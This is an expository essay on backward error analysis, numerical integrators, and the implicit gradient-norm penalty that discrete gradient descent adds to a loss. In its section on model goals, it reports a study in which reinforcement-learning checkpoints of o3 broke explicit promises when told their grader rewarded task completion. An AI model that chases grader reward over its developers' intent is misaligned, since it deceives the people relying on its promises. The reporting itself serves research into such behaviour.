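# Do discrete training steps optimise an objective nobody wrote down? Backward error analysis and the modified loss

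## What it means for training to optimise something other than its stated loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the function do well on a set of examples. Developers begin with a training specification, which consists of a loss (in reinforcement learning, a reward), the data used to compute it, and any penalties they add deliberately. The loss E assigns a number to every setting θ of the parameters, and this number is lower when the network's outputs fit the data better. Training lowers E through many small changes to θ.

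Developers choose the size of those corrections so that training runs fast without diverging. The size does not appear in E, but backward error analysis, a technique from the study of numerical methods, gives a reason to think it affects more than speed and stability. With corrections of finite size, training can follow the slope of a slightly different function that nobody wrote down.

### Gradient descent and the path it approximates

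The gradient ∇E(θ) records how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent, the simplest training method, subtracts a multiple of it:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − h∇E(θₙ)

The multiplier h is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch training computes the gradient from the whole dataset. Most developers use mini-batch training, which saves computation by estimating the gradient from a small random sample at each step, but adds noise.

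As the step size h shrinks towards zero, the steps of gradient descent approach a smooth curve, the gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇E(θ). The loss E can never rise along this curve, because dE/dt = −‖∇E‖². Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, derives gradient descent from the flow with a single approximation. The flow's position after a time h depends on the gradient at every point along the way, but gradient descent uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole interval, which numerical analysts call the explicit Euler method. Each update therefore follows a straight line while the flow curves. Rosca calls the resulting gap discretisation drift. Because of this drift, gradient descent can increase the loss, unlike the flow, and it can diverge.

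In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) train a model with two parameters, f(x) = abx, on one data point, x = 1 and y = 0.6. The loss is E(a, b) = (0.6 − ab)²/2, which is zero wherever ab = 0.6. Those points form a hyperbola, like the level floor of a curving valley.

The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of E, describes how tightly the valley walls curve. Its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, measures curvature in the most strongly curved direction. On the valley floor, one eigenvalue is zero because the loss does not change along the floor, and the other is a² + b². The valley is therefore narrow far out along its arms and widest where a and b are equal, at about 0.77 each.

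Start at a = 2.8, b = 3.5, as Barrett and Dherin do. One step with h = 0.025 goes to about (2.00, 2.86). In the same time the gradient flow gets only as far as (2.19, 3.04), because the slope eases off on the way down. Both eventually reach the floor, in different places:

| | a | b | Loss | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the gradient flow | 0.28 | 2.12 | 0 | 4.57 |
| End of gradient descent, h = 0.025 | 0.30 | 2.02 | 0 | 4.18 |
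| Flattest point on the floor | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.20 |

The change in b² − a² explains the shift. Along the flow, a² and b² change at the same rate, so b² − a² keeps its starting value of 4.41. A gradient step multiplies b² − a² by 1 − h²(0.6 − ab)², which here is slightly less than one, so the difference shrinks a little with each step. The smaller it is when the run reaches the valley floor, the further the end point has moved towards the wide part of the valley, where a and b are equal. More than half of this movement comes from the first step, when the error is largest. With h = 0.001 the effect is negligible. With h = 0.18 the first step jumps across the valley and lands near (−3.0, −1.1), and Barrett and Dherin's plot shows the run bouncing around before it happens to settle.

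### A different path, different minima, or a different choice among them

The usual way to study such an error is to measure how far the steps stray from the flow of E. Backward error analysis instead looks for another differential equation whose solution passes through the steps. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) constructs this equation by adding corrections in powers of h to the original one. Keeping the corrections up to order n leaves an error of order hⁿ⁺² after one step. For full-batch gradient descent, the first correction is also the gradient of a function, so the steps follow the flow of a modified loss, E plus a small penalty on large gradients, more closely than the flow of E.

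The phrase "training optimises the wrong thing" combines several claims. One is only that the updates follow the gradient flow of a function other than the stated loss. This claim is about the path the parameters take, and it can be true even if the points where training can end are unchanged.

For full-batch gradient descent with this first correction, Barrett and Dherin prove that if the loss is never negative, every local minimum of E is also a local minimum of the modified loss, and the two functions are zero at exactly the same points. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero. This rules out, for this case, the much stronger claim that the modified loss has its minima elsewhere, so that a network trained to completion would no longer minimise the stated loss.

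Discrete steps don't change the minima, but they still affect which one training reaches because they alter its route. In the curved valley, both runs end with a loss of zero, but at different minima.

### Why the choice matters when parameters outnumber data

If a loss had a single minimum there would be nothing to select. Neural networks often have far more parameters than data points, a condition called overparameterisation, and *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) shows what follows for the minima. With n parameters and d data points, n larger than d, the points of lowest loss usually form a surface of n − d dimensions. The valley above, with two parameters and one data point, has a floor of dimension one. (Large language models fit this count less neatly, since developers usually train them on more tokens of text than they have parameters, and the loss stays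 well above zero.)

Every point on the valley floor computes the same function, 0.6x, so the two end points give identical predictions. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives an equally small problem in which the choice of solution does affect predictions. The task is to find two weights satisfying x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Gradient flow from the origin ends at (1/5, 2/5), the solution nearest to the origin. If each weight is instead written as a square, and the flow runs on the square roots from a tiny positive start, it ends close to (0, 1/2), a solution whose first weight is zero. Both solutions fit the data when read as linear models, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 0.2 and the second about 0. Zhao calls this kind of preference implicit regularisation, and warns that the term does not imply that the preferred solution works better on new data.

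In the plain version of that problem, the step size doesn't affect where training ends. From the origin, every gradient step points along (1, 2), so any h small enough to converge leads to (1/5, 2/5). A modified loss still exists, but it doesn't change this end point. In the version with squared weights, the step size can change the end point. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, study related models with many layers, where gradient flow from a small start also favours nearly sparse solutions, and quantify how the step size alters that bias.

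Real networks that fit their training data almost equally well can perform very differently on new data. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs, and varied the scale of the random starting parameters. With mini-batches of 128 images and a small step size of 0.001, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% down to 58.6%. The gap was essentially unchanged after 5,000 passes through the data.

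With mini-batches of 16, increasing the step size from h = 0.001 to h = 0.1 reduced the gap between the best and worst starting scale from 22.8 percentage points to 4.5. This would be expected if finite steps help to select the minimum, but it does not isolate that effect, because larger steps also move the parameters further and amplify the sampling noise. A well-tuned recipe with momentum, weight decay and augmented data closed the gap completely, at 94.2% accuracy. Selection among minima can therefore matter a great deal, but the starting scale may not matter at all in a good training setup.

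Trained networks can also differ in ways that test accuracy doesn't show. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which deals with financial time series, reports that the choice of optimiser can decide which function training arrives at even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) attributes the neglect of such differences to intuitions from convex, bowl-shaped problems, where the optimiser affects only how quickly training reaches the bottom. (This is strictly true only if there is a single lowest point; Zhao's plain problem is convex but has a whole line of solutions.) In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned handwritten digits two classes at a time. It lost accuracy on the earlier digits much more sharply under the optimiser Adam than under Shampoo, which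 takes account of how parameters interact. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help, so step size is an unlikely cause there, which suggests that not every difference between optimisers is a discretisation effect.

### What to ask of a training method

Backward error analysis can produce a modified equation without producing a modified loss. The equation gives a corrected direction of travel at every point, but there may be no function for which these are the downhill directions. If they run in a circle, no such function exists, because its value would have to decrease all the way around and still return to where it started.

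Where a modified loss does exist, its series of corrections has to be cut off somewhere because, as Barrett and Dherin note, the full series generally diverges. The theory guarantees the truncated version's accuracy only below a certain step size, which depends on how large the gradients get near the starting point. Barrett and Dherin did not calculate that limit for a real network, though their experiments suggest that the safe range overlaps substantially with the step sizes people use. Small errors at each step can still add up over a long run, and at larger step sizes training may reach the edge of stability, a regime of persistent oscillation in which the series fails.

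The plain weight problem and the curved valley both have an accurate modified loss at small h, but the step size changes the final parameters in only one of them. So even when the modified loss describes the training path accurately, we need separate proofs or experiments to establish where training ends and whether the resulting network behaves differently.

### The objective of training and the goals of a model

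Backward error analysis concerns the function that training descends, not any goal the trained model may pursue when it acts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a model, and once training is over, the model's outputs no longer depend on it. The mesa-objective is the criterion a model uses if it runs a search of its own, over plans for instance. Many models run no such search and have no mesa-objective, just as a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimising anything.

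Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things score the same, and their behaviour differs only when the doors are blue. This closely resembles the selection among minima described above, and the step size could in principle influence which agent training produces. But the modified loss distinguishes parameter settings by the steepness of E around them, and a preference for gentle slopes is not, on its face, a preference for doors over redness. Linking the two would require separate evidence.

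An implicit penalty from the step size differs from two problems that safety researchers describe, because it can arise even when the specification is flawless and the model has no goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" when the goal that developers or users state is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend, and "goal misgeneralisation" when a model draws the wrong lesson from its training data. It illustrates the latter with an agent that learned to collect a coin from a fixed spot and still went to that spot after researchers moved the coin.

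Testing for a model's goals also takes a different sort of experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 model followed its developers' intentions or the preferences of the automated grader that scored it. Both policies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers fine-tuned copies of checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, using synthetic documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers needed only the models' behaviour to find this,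 not the equation that the parameter updates had followed.

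## A numerical oscillator and the equation its integrator really solves

Numerical analysts have two ways to judge an inexact answer. Suppose a calculation returns 1.4 for the square root of 2. The forward error is the distance from the right answer, about 0.014. The backward error is the smallest change to the question that would make the answer right. Since 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96, the backward error is 0.04. If the 2 came from a measurement accurate to a few per cent, 1.4 is as good an answer as anyone could expect. *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the general test of a good solution as whether its backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data.

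The British mathematician James Wilkinson developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s. He first used it on the zeros of polynomials, though its biggest successes came in linear algebra. Many people instead trace its origin to a wartime episode that Hammarling and Higham retell. Wilkinson solved twelve linear equations on a desk calculator, carrying ten digits, and saw so many digits cancel that he expected at most six correct figures. But when he substituted his solution back into the equations, the mismatch was surprisingly small. Iserles and Quispel (2016), in *Why geometric numerical integration?*, sum up his question as "which nearby problem is solved exactly by our method?"

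For a differential equation, the nearby problem is another differential equation. Warming and Hyett applied this idea in the 1970s to finite-difference schemes, which replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points. *Backward Error Analysis for Numerical Integrators* (Reich, 1999) lists their work among the early papers on the subject. *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators* (Hairer and Lubich, 1997) still described its use for ordinary differential equations as very recent. The standard account is now the textbook *Geometric Numerical Integration* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2006).

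### Finding the first correction

Take an equation x′ = f(x), where x may be a list of many numbers. Explicit Euler with step size h replaces x by x + hf(x). We want a modified equation

x′ = f(x) + hf₁(x) + h²f₂(x) + …

whose solution lands on the same point after a time h. The lecture notes *Backward Error Analysis* find the unknown functions by comparing Taylor series. Over a time h, any smooth solution moves from x to x + hx′ + (h²/2)x″ + …. The modified equation supplies x′, and the chain rule gives x″ = f′f plus terms of order h. Here f′ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of f, and f′f is that matrix times the vector f. Collecting powers of h, the solution after one step is

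x + hf + h²(f₁ + ½f′f) + terms of order h³.

The Euler step has no h² term, so the bracket must vanish:

f₁ = −½f′f

The vector f′f is the acceleration along the true path. An Euler step is straight, so it omits the acceleration's contribution to the movement, ½h²f′f. The modified equation removes the same contribution by subtracting ½hf′f from the velocity over a step of length h. Gradient descent is explicit Euler with f = −∇E, so the same formula gives its first correction.

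The h³ terms fix the next function, f₂ = ⅓f′f′f + (1/12)f″(f, f), where f″(f, f) is the second derivative of f applied twice in the direction f. We can find further functions the same way as long as f has enough derivatives. Including f₁ reduces the mismatch over a fixed time interval from order h to order h².

The lecture notes apply this to x′ = x² with x(0) = 1. The true solution, 1/(1 − t), becomes infinite at t = 1. Explicit Euler stays finite at every step, so it misses this qualitative behaviour. The modified equation x′ = x² − hx³ matches Euler here, because its solution exists for all time.

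A defect of the truncated modified equation is that its solution levels off at x = 1/h, whereas explicit Euler adds hx² at every step and keeps growing. This happens because the series was cut after one correction. At x = 1/h that correction is as large as the original term and cancels it, so the truncation is unreliable there. A truncated modified equation can therefore have a resting point that the numerical method lacks.

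### Explicit Euler on an oscillator

A weight on a frictionless spring, in suitable units, obeys

q′ = p, p′ = −q

where q is the position and p the momentum. Its energy, H = ½(p² + q²), stays constant, so the point (q, p) travels around a circle. One explicit Euler step replaces q by q + hp and p by p − hq. Squaring and adding the new values gives

(q + hp)² + (p − hq)² = (1 + h²)(p² + q²)

so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1 that is one per cent a step, and after 100 steps the energy has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70. The path is an outward spiral.

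For this system, applying the Jacobian twice reverses the sign of a vector, so f′f = −(q, p) and f₁ is half of (q, p), an arrow pointing straight away from the centre. The modified equation is

q′ = p + (h/2)q, p′ = −q + (h/2)p

and along its solutions dH/dt = hH. The energy grows as e^(ht). A hundred steps of 0.1 cover a time of 10, so ht = 1 and the predicted factor is e, about 2.72. The original equation predicts no growth at all.

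Di Giovacchino, Higham and Zygalakis (2024) use the same oscillator as the introductory example in *Backward Error Analysis and the Qualitative Behaviour of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, though they give its growth rate as ½hH, which is half the correct value. They run it to a time of 15 at a range of step sizes. Their plots show that explicit Euler's distance from the original solution shrinks in proportion to h, and its distance from the modified solution in proportion to h², as expected.

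More corrections bring the prediction closer still. The table shows the results of following each equation from q = 1, p = 0 for a time of 10, with h = 0.1. Explicit Euler itself finishes with 2.7048 times its starting energy.

| Equation | Final energy / starting energy | Distance from explicit Euler's end point |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.646 |
| With the h correction | 2.7183 | 0.055 |
| With corrections up to h² | 2.7183 | 0.0041 |
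| With corrections up to h³ | 2.7047 | 0.0003 |

The h² correction does not change the energy but slows the rotation slightly, since an Euler step turns the point through 0.0997 radians instead of 0.1. The h³ correction slightly reduces the growth rate.

A smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't remove it. At h = 0.001 the energy still doubles by time 693, after about 110 oscillations. In a more complicated system this slow drift can change the kind of motion. The lecture notes simulate a pendulum for 200 steps of 0.1, starting from a position where a real pendulum would swing back and forth for ever. Under explicit Euler it gains energy until it goes over the top. Implicit Euler, which uses the slope at the end of each step, has a first correction of the opposite sign, +½f′f. With it, the same pendulum loses energy and spirals in towards rest.

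The growth depends on the rotation as much as on the step. Explicit Euler steps in a straight line along the tangent, so on a circle a step of any size lands outside the circle. For a ball rolling straight into a bowl, the steps would have to be much larger before overshooting caused growth. Rotation of this kind also arises when two networks train against each other.

### An integrator that conserves a different energy

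Symplectic Euler makes one change. It updates p first and then uses the new p to update q. Writing P and Q for the new values,

P = p − hq, Q = q + hP.

The computer does the same amount of arithmetic as before, and the method is still only first-order accurate, but it has an exact conservation law. From the update rules, Q − hP = q and P + hq = p, so

P² + Q² − hPQ = P² + Qq = P² + hPq + q² = Pp + q² = p² + q² − hpq.

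Each step leaves the quantity p² + q² − hpq unchanged, so the points lie on a fixed ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees and slightly different from the true circle. If the run starts at q = 1, p = 0 with h = 0.1, the energy is always between 0.952 and 1.053 times its starting value. After 100 steps, the energy is 0.956 times its starting value and the point is 0.03 away from the true solution, compared with 0.65 for explicit Euler.

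The original oscillator conserves p² + q². Nobody specified the extra term −hpq, which comes from the step size and the order of the two updates. If the program updates q before p, the conserved quantity becomes p² + q² + hpq, although both orders approximate the same oscillator equally well.

Traditional error analysis would miss most of this. As Di Giovacchino and colleagues point out, it classes explicit and symplectic Euler together as first-order methods. The modified equations separate them at once. For symplectic Euler the first-order version is

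q′ = p − (h/2)q, p′ = −q + (h/2)p.

In place of explicit Euler's outward push in every direction, this has an inward push on q and an outward push on p. The true energy H changes at the rate (h/2)(p² − q²), which is positive on some parts of the orbit and negative on others, and averages out over a revolution. (Di Giovacchino and colleagues give the rate as zero. What this equation conserves exactly is H − (h/2)pq, half the quantity above.)

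The practical advantage was known long before this explanation. Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, credits René de Vogelaere, who noticed the good long-run behaviour of both versions of symplectic Euler in a technical report of 1956. Hairer also gives the modified energy for any particle with position q in a potential U(q):

½p² + U(q) − (h/2)U′(q)p + (h²/12)(U′(q)² + U″(q)p²) + …

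For the oscillator, U = ½q² and the series adds up to (p² + q² − hpq) times a constant close to one half. The sum is rarely this simple for other potentials. Hairer's example uses a potential with two valleys, U = ½(q² − 1)², and a fairly large step of 0.3. Explicit Euler spirals away from the bottom of a valley, while symplectic Euler appears to stay on a closed curve. In both cases, the truncated modified equation follows the numerical points very closely.

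### Why symplectic methods have a modified energy

The oscillator, the pendulum and the two-valley problem are Hamiltonian systems. In such a system, a single function H determines the motion through q′ = ∂H/∂p and p′ = −∂H/∂q, and the motion conserves H. With one position and one momentum, the motion also preserves area in the (q, p) plane. A patch of starting points may stretch and bend, but its area stays the same. A numerical method is symplectic if its steps share this property, or its generalisation to more variables. Symplectic Euler preserves area exactly. Explicit Euler is not symplectic, because on the oscillator it multiplies the area of every patch by 1 + h² per step.

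This is enough to produce a modified energy at every order. Suppose the modified equation, truncated at some power of h, is Hamiltonian. Its exact flow then preserves area, as does the numerical step. To leading order, these two maps differ by the next correction, so the correction cannot squeeze or expand patches anywhere. A vector field in the plane with this property comes from a Hamiltonian function of its own. Adding that function to the modified energy extends the result by one order.

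If the region has holes, the pieces of such a function might not join into one that has a single value at each point. Hairer and Lubich note that Hairer's 1994 proof rules this out for a broad class of methods, because it builds each correction to the energy directly from H and its derivatives.

Reich turned the induction into a general theorem. If a differential equation has a certain structure and the numerical method preserves it, every truncated modified equation has that structure too. His examples include conserved quantities, volume preservation, symmetry under time reversal and Hamiltonian form. Gradient form is not among them, so a modified loss for gradient descent does not follow from this theorem and needs a separate calculation.

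### Where to cut the series

Because the oscillator is linear, its full series of corrections adds up to one exact modified equation for any h below 1. For most equations, though, the series diverges. Hairer and Lubich give the simple example of x′ = f(t) solved with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step. The corrections are then the terms of the Euler–Maclaurin formula, a series that usually diverges.

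Each further correction involves a higher derivative of f, and even for a well-behaved function the kth derivative can grow like k!. The factor hᵏ shrinks quickly, but the growth of k! eventually outweighs it, so the corrections get smaller at first and then grow without limit. It is therefore best to stop near the smallest correction.

Hairer and Lubich proved how good the result is. They assume that f is analytic, which means that a convergent Taylor series represents it near each point, and that M bounds its size within a distance R of the current point, complex values included. Define

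h₀ = R / (2e²νM)

where ν depends only on the method and is about 2.6 for explicit Euler. If h is at most h₀/2, and we keep about h₀/h terms, the gap between the numerical step and the modified solution after one step is at most

0.032 R e^(−h₀/h).

As h decreases, this gap shrinks faster than any fixed power of h. When h is a tenth of h₀, the exponential factor is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and halving the step reduces it to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Their proof covers Runge–Kutta methods (a large family that includes explicit and implicit Euler) and other methods with a similar expansion. Reich's shorter proof covers any analytic one-step method, with a smaller constant in the exponent.

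Both conditions limit how far the theorem applies to training. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its kink at zero makes the loss non-analytic there, so the estimate does not apply to a step that crosses a kink.

The limit on h is also very conservative. For explicit Euler on the oscillator, the constants give a guarantee only for steps below about 0.0065. The run above used a step fifteen times as large, and three corrections still predicted its end point to within 0.0003.

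### How long the agreement lasts

The small errors at each step build up at a rate that depends on how the differential equation affects small disturbances. Hairer and Lubich distinguish three cases, provided that the solution stays in a bounded region where f is analytic. If nearby solutions move closer together, the numerical points stay exponentially close to the modified solution forever. If nearby solutions stay roughly the same distance apart, the numerical points stay close for a time of order 1/h² with a first-order method. If nearby solutions separate exponentially, as in chaotic systems, the numerical points are guaranteed to stay close only for a time of order 1/h.

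A symplectic method keeps its modified energy nearly constant for far longer. Under the same conditions, the modified energy stays constant to within an error of order e^(−h\*/2h) for a time of h e^(h\*/2h), where h\* is the smallest value of h₀ over the region. If h\* is forty times the step size, this is about 500 million steps. Over that time, the true energy stays within a band whose width is of order h for a first-order method.

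The guarantee holds for a long time because it only bounds the energy. A small error in the system's predicted position can grow through all the later steps. An error in the modified energy doesn't grow this way, because the exact modified motion conserves that energy along every path. Each numerical step changes the modified energy by a tiny amount, and at worst these changes add up in proportion to the number of steps. A simulation of a chaotic system can therefore lose track of the true path quite early and still have nearly the right energy much later.

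In *Asymptotic expansions and backward analysis for numerical integrators*, Hairer and Lubich compared backward error analysis with the older practice of expanding the forward error in powers of the step size h. The two are formally equivalent as infinite series, but after truncation only the backward expansion keeps the structure of the problem and the exponentially small long-time errors.

Iserles and Quispel state that the energy result also requires a constant step size. The oscillator's conserved quantity contains h, so every change of step size puts the method on a different ellipse, and a program that keeps adjusting its steps may gradually drift away from the original energy.

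The step h must also be small compared with the period of the fastest motion in the system. Hairer warns that backward error analysis gives no information unless hω is small, where ω is the highest frequency. Our oscillator has ω = 1, and its exact formula shows how a conservation law can become useless at large steps. The points with a given value of p² + q² − hpq form an ellipse only while h is less than 2. Above 2 they form a hyperbola, whose branches extend to infinity. Symplectic Euler still conserves the quantity exactly, but the position and momentum grow without bound.

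An integrator may work well even when its step size is too large for backward error analysis, provided the step is small enough to avoid instability. Hairer simulated 100 particles in a plane, with forces that attract at a distance and repel close up, using Störmer–Verlet, a symplectic method popular in molecular dynamics. The highest frequencies ω were a little below 25. With a step size of h = 0.06, hω was about 1.5 and the energy error soon became very large. With h = 0.04, the energy held steady, even though hω was about 1, still far too large for backward error analysis. Hairer had no explanation for this, since his other technique for fast oscillations needs frequencies that stay nearly constant, and these kept changing.

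## Full-batch gradient descent and the gradient-norm penalty

For gradient descent, f = −∇E, and the Jacobian f′ is −H, where H is the Hessian of the loss. The product f′f is therefore (−H)(−∇E) = H∇E, and the first correction, −½f′f, becomes

f₁ = −½H∇E.

This is the downhill direction of a function. The gradient of ½‖f‖² is always the transpose of f′ times f, and this equals f′f when f′ is symmetric, as a Hessian is. So H∇E is the gradient of ½‖∇E‖², and the corrected equation is θ′ = −∇Ẽ, with the modified loss

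Ẽ(θ) = E(θ) + (h/4)‖∇E(θ)‖².

Barrett and Dherin presented this result in 2021 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. After one step, gradient descent is a distance of order h² from the flow of E, but only of order h³ from the flow of Ẽ. Halving a small step size therefore divides the first gap by about four and the second by about eight. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues credit two earlier groups, in 2017 and 2019, with the same modified loss. Barrett and Dherin's contribution was to treat the extra term as a regulariser, a penalty that steers training towards certain solutions.

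*Learning the identity* (2026) derives the same term in the opposite direction. It starts from the flow of E + hR, with R unknown, and solves for the R that makes the flow agree with a gradient step up to order h². This gives ∇R = ½H∇E, so R = ¼‖∇E‖².

Every update is exactly −h∇E, so the training program never computes this penalty. It appears only when we look for the smooth path that the updates lie on. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) fits hidden penalties to the difference between a network's actual updates and its loss gradients. For plain full-batch gradient descent that difference is zero at every step, so any measurement of the penalty needs the continuous path as its reference.

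### Why a penalty on slope acts on curvature

People often call the term a curvature penalty, although its formula contains only the slope of the loss. The penalty affects the parameters through its gradient, (h/2)H∇E, which contains the Hessian H. If the loss is linear, the Hessian is zero however steep the slope, so the penalty is constant and gradient descent follows the gradient flow of E exactly.

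Where the loss curves, the effect depends on direction. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the modified flow moves at 1 + hλ/2 times the speed of the original flow. It moves faster down the steep walls of a valley, where λ is large and positive, and moves away from a saddle point more slowly in directions where λ is negative.

This explains the speed across a valley, but the choice between minima depends on movement along it. Suppose the valley has a cross-section E = ½Sx², where x is the distance from the floor and S the curvature of the walls. The squared slope is S²x², or 2SE, so

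Ẽ = E(1 + hS/2).

At a given height above the valley floor, the modified loss Ẽ is larger where the walls are steeper. If S varies along the valley, the downhill direction of Ẽ on the wall leans towards the wider part of the valley. This lean is proportional to E and vanishes on the floor, so a run that has already reached a narrow minimum stays there.

The same is true of any minimum, because the penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin stress that the penalty therefore doesn't help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum. They also describe a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, where the penalty favours no minimum over another because the circular floor is equally flat all the way around.

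The modified loss can also have stationary points that E lacks. Since ∇Ẽ = (I + (h/2)H)∇E, they occur where H has an eigenvalue of −2/h and the gradient lies along its eigenvector. Such points are artefacts of cutting off the series, like the false resting point in the x′ = x² example.

For a network trained on squared error, the penalty has a form that refers to the data. Let εᵢ be the network's error on example i, and let E be the sum of the εᵢ². Barrett and Dherin show that the penalty is then

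h Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here K, the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of two errors. It measures how much an update aimed at one example also changes the output on another. When two errors have opposite signs, their product is negative, so a larger K makes the penalty smaller. The formula therefore doesn't support the inference that training pushes K between different examples towards zero, so that learning one example disturbs the others less.

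### A test with one parameter

The modified loss is easiest to check on E = ½Sx². Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − hS at each step, so if hS is below 1, x decays with exponent −ln(1 − hS) per step. Over the time h that corresponds to one step, the gradient flow of E has exponent hS. The modified loss is ½S(1 + hS/2)x², so its flow has exponent hS + (hS)²/2.

These are the first terms of a familiar series:

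−ln(1 − hS) = hS + (hS)²/2 + (hS)³/3 + …

| hS | Flow of E | Flow of the modified loss | With the h² correction too | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.305 | 1.548 | 2.303 |

At hS = 0.1, the flow of the modified loss matches gradient descent almost exactly. At hS = 0.5, the modified loss accounts for about two thirds of the difference in decay rate between gradient descent and the flow of E, and at hS = 0.9 for less than a third. At hS = 0.9, one gradient step removes 90% of the distance to the minimum, while the modified flow removes 73% in the same time and the original flow 59%.

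With many parameters and a quadratic loss, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Whether a step size is small therefore depends on its product with the curvature. A step size of 0.01 is small if the sharpness is 10 and large if it is 90. The modified loss can be accurate in most directions but inaccurate in the few with the highest curvature.

### Beyond hS = 1

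When hS is exactly 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step, which no smooth flow can do in finite time. When hS is greater than 1, each step crosses to the other side of the minimum. A flow in x alone cannot reproduce this, because it would have to pass through x = 0, where it would stop because the gradient and every correction to it are zero.

The modified loss does not predict this. At hS = 2.5, gradient descent multiplies x by −1.5 at each step and diverges, while the modified flow shrinks x to less than half a per cent of its size over the time of one step. Adding further corrections makes the mismatch worse, because every term of the series speeds up the predicted decay.

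In *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, Rosca and three colleagues get past this barrier with complex numbers. They keep the part of each correction that has the form HⁿE′, a power of the Hessian times the gradient, and add up all orders. In one dimension, the resulting equation, which they call the principal flow, is

x′ = (1/h) ln(1 − hS) x.

If hS is greater than 1, the logarithm is ln(hS − 1) + iπ. The imaginary part rotates x by half a turn in the complex plane during each step, so the path goes around the minimum instead of through it and returns to the real line at the end of the step, at (1 − hS)x. This reproduces gradient descent exactly, including the shrinking oscillation when hS is between 1 and 2 and the divergence when hS is above 2.

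For a general loss, the principal flow multiplies the gradient along each eigenvector of the Hessian by ln(1 − hλ)/(hλ) instead of the −1 used in gradient flow. It leaves out all terms with third or higher derivatives of E, so it is exact only for quadratic losses. In tests on a small network, it stayed closer to gradient descent over a few steps than the flow of E or the flow of the modified loss did. Over longer stretches, its error built up when the sharpness was above 2/h. Rosca and colleagues think this probably happens because, when the loss isn't quadratic, nothing forces the path back to real values at each step. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it repeatedly needs every eigenvalue of the Hessian.

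The principal flow describes the oscillation but does not give an objective, because it is not, in general, the gradient flow of a real-valued function. *Rod Flow* (2026) uses only real numbers by tracking the midpoint and extent of the oscillation, and applies the usual first correction to the midpoint.

### The curved valley

In the two-parameter model f(x) = abx, gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b², but discrete steps break this conservation law. Write r = y − abx for the residual, so that E = ½r². A step adds hbxr to a and haxr to b. When we square both and subtract, the cross terms 2habxr cancel, leaving

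a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − h²r²x²).

We can now ask whether the modified loss changes the imbalance by the right amount.

The squared gradient is (a² + b²)x²r², which makes the modified loss

Ẽ = E(1 + (h/2)(a² + b²)x²).

The second factor grows with distance from the origin, and so adds an inward pull of hx²E times the parameter vector. The pull reduces the larger of a² and b² more than the smaller. Along the modified flow,

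d(a² − b²)/dt = −hr²x²(a² − b²).

If r barely changes during a step, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of e^(−h²r²x²) in time h. To leading order this is 1 − h²r²x², the same as for gradient descent.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, analyse this model for x = 1 and find that the sharpness at any minimum is √((a² − b²)² + 4y²). Since the data fix y, the sharpness at a minimum varies only with the size of the imbalance a² − b², and a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum.

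The modified flow matches gradient descent only to leading order, so the two differ at a realistic step size. In the run from a = 2.8, b = 3.5 with h = 0.025, gradient descent reduces the imbalance b² − a² from 4.41 to 4.01. The modified flow, integrated numerically from the same point, reduces it to 4.12, about 70% of that change. It ends at a sharpness of 4.29, against 4.18 for gradient descent. Most of the error arises at the start of the run, where the sharpness S is about 29 and hS is about 0.73. The approximation is better near the valley floor, where hS is about 0.1, but by then the residual is so small that the imbalance hardly changes.

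Barrett and Dherin expect that in large networks, too, the penalty matters most at the start of training, when it can direct the search towards flatter regions.

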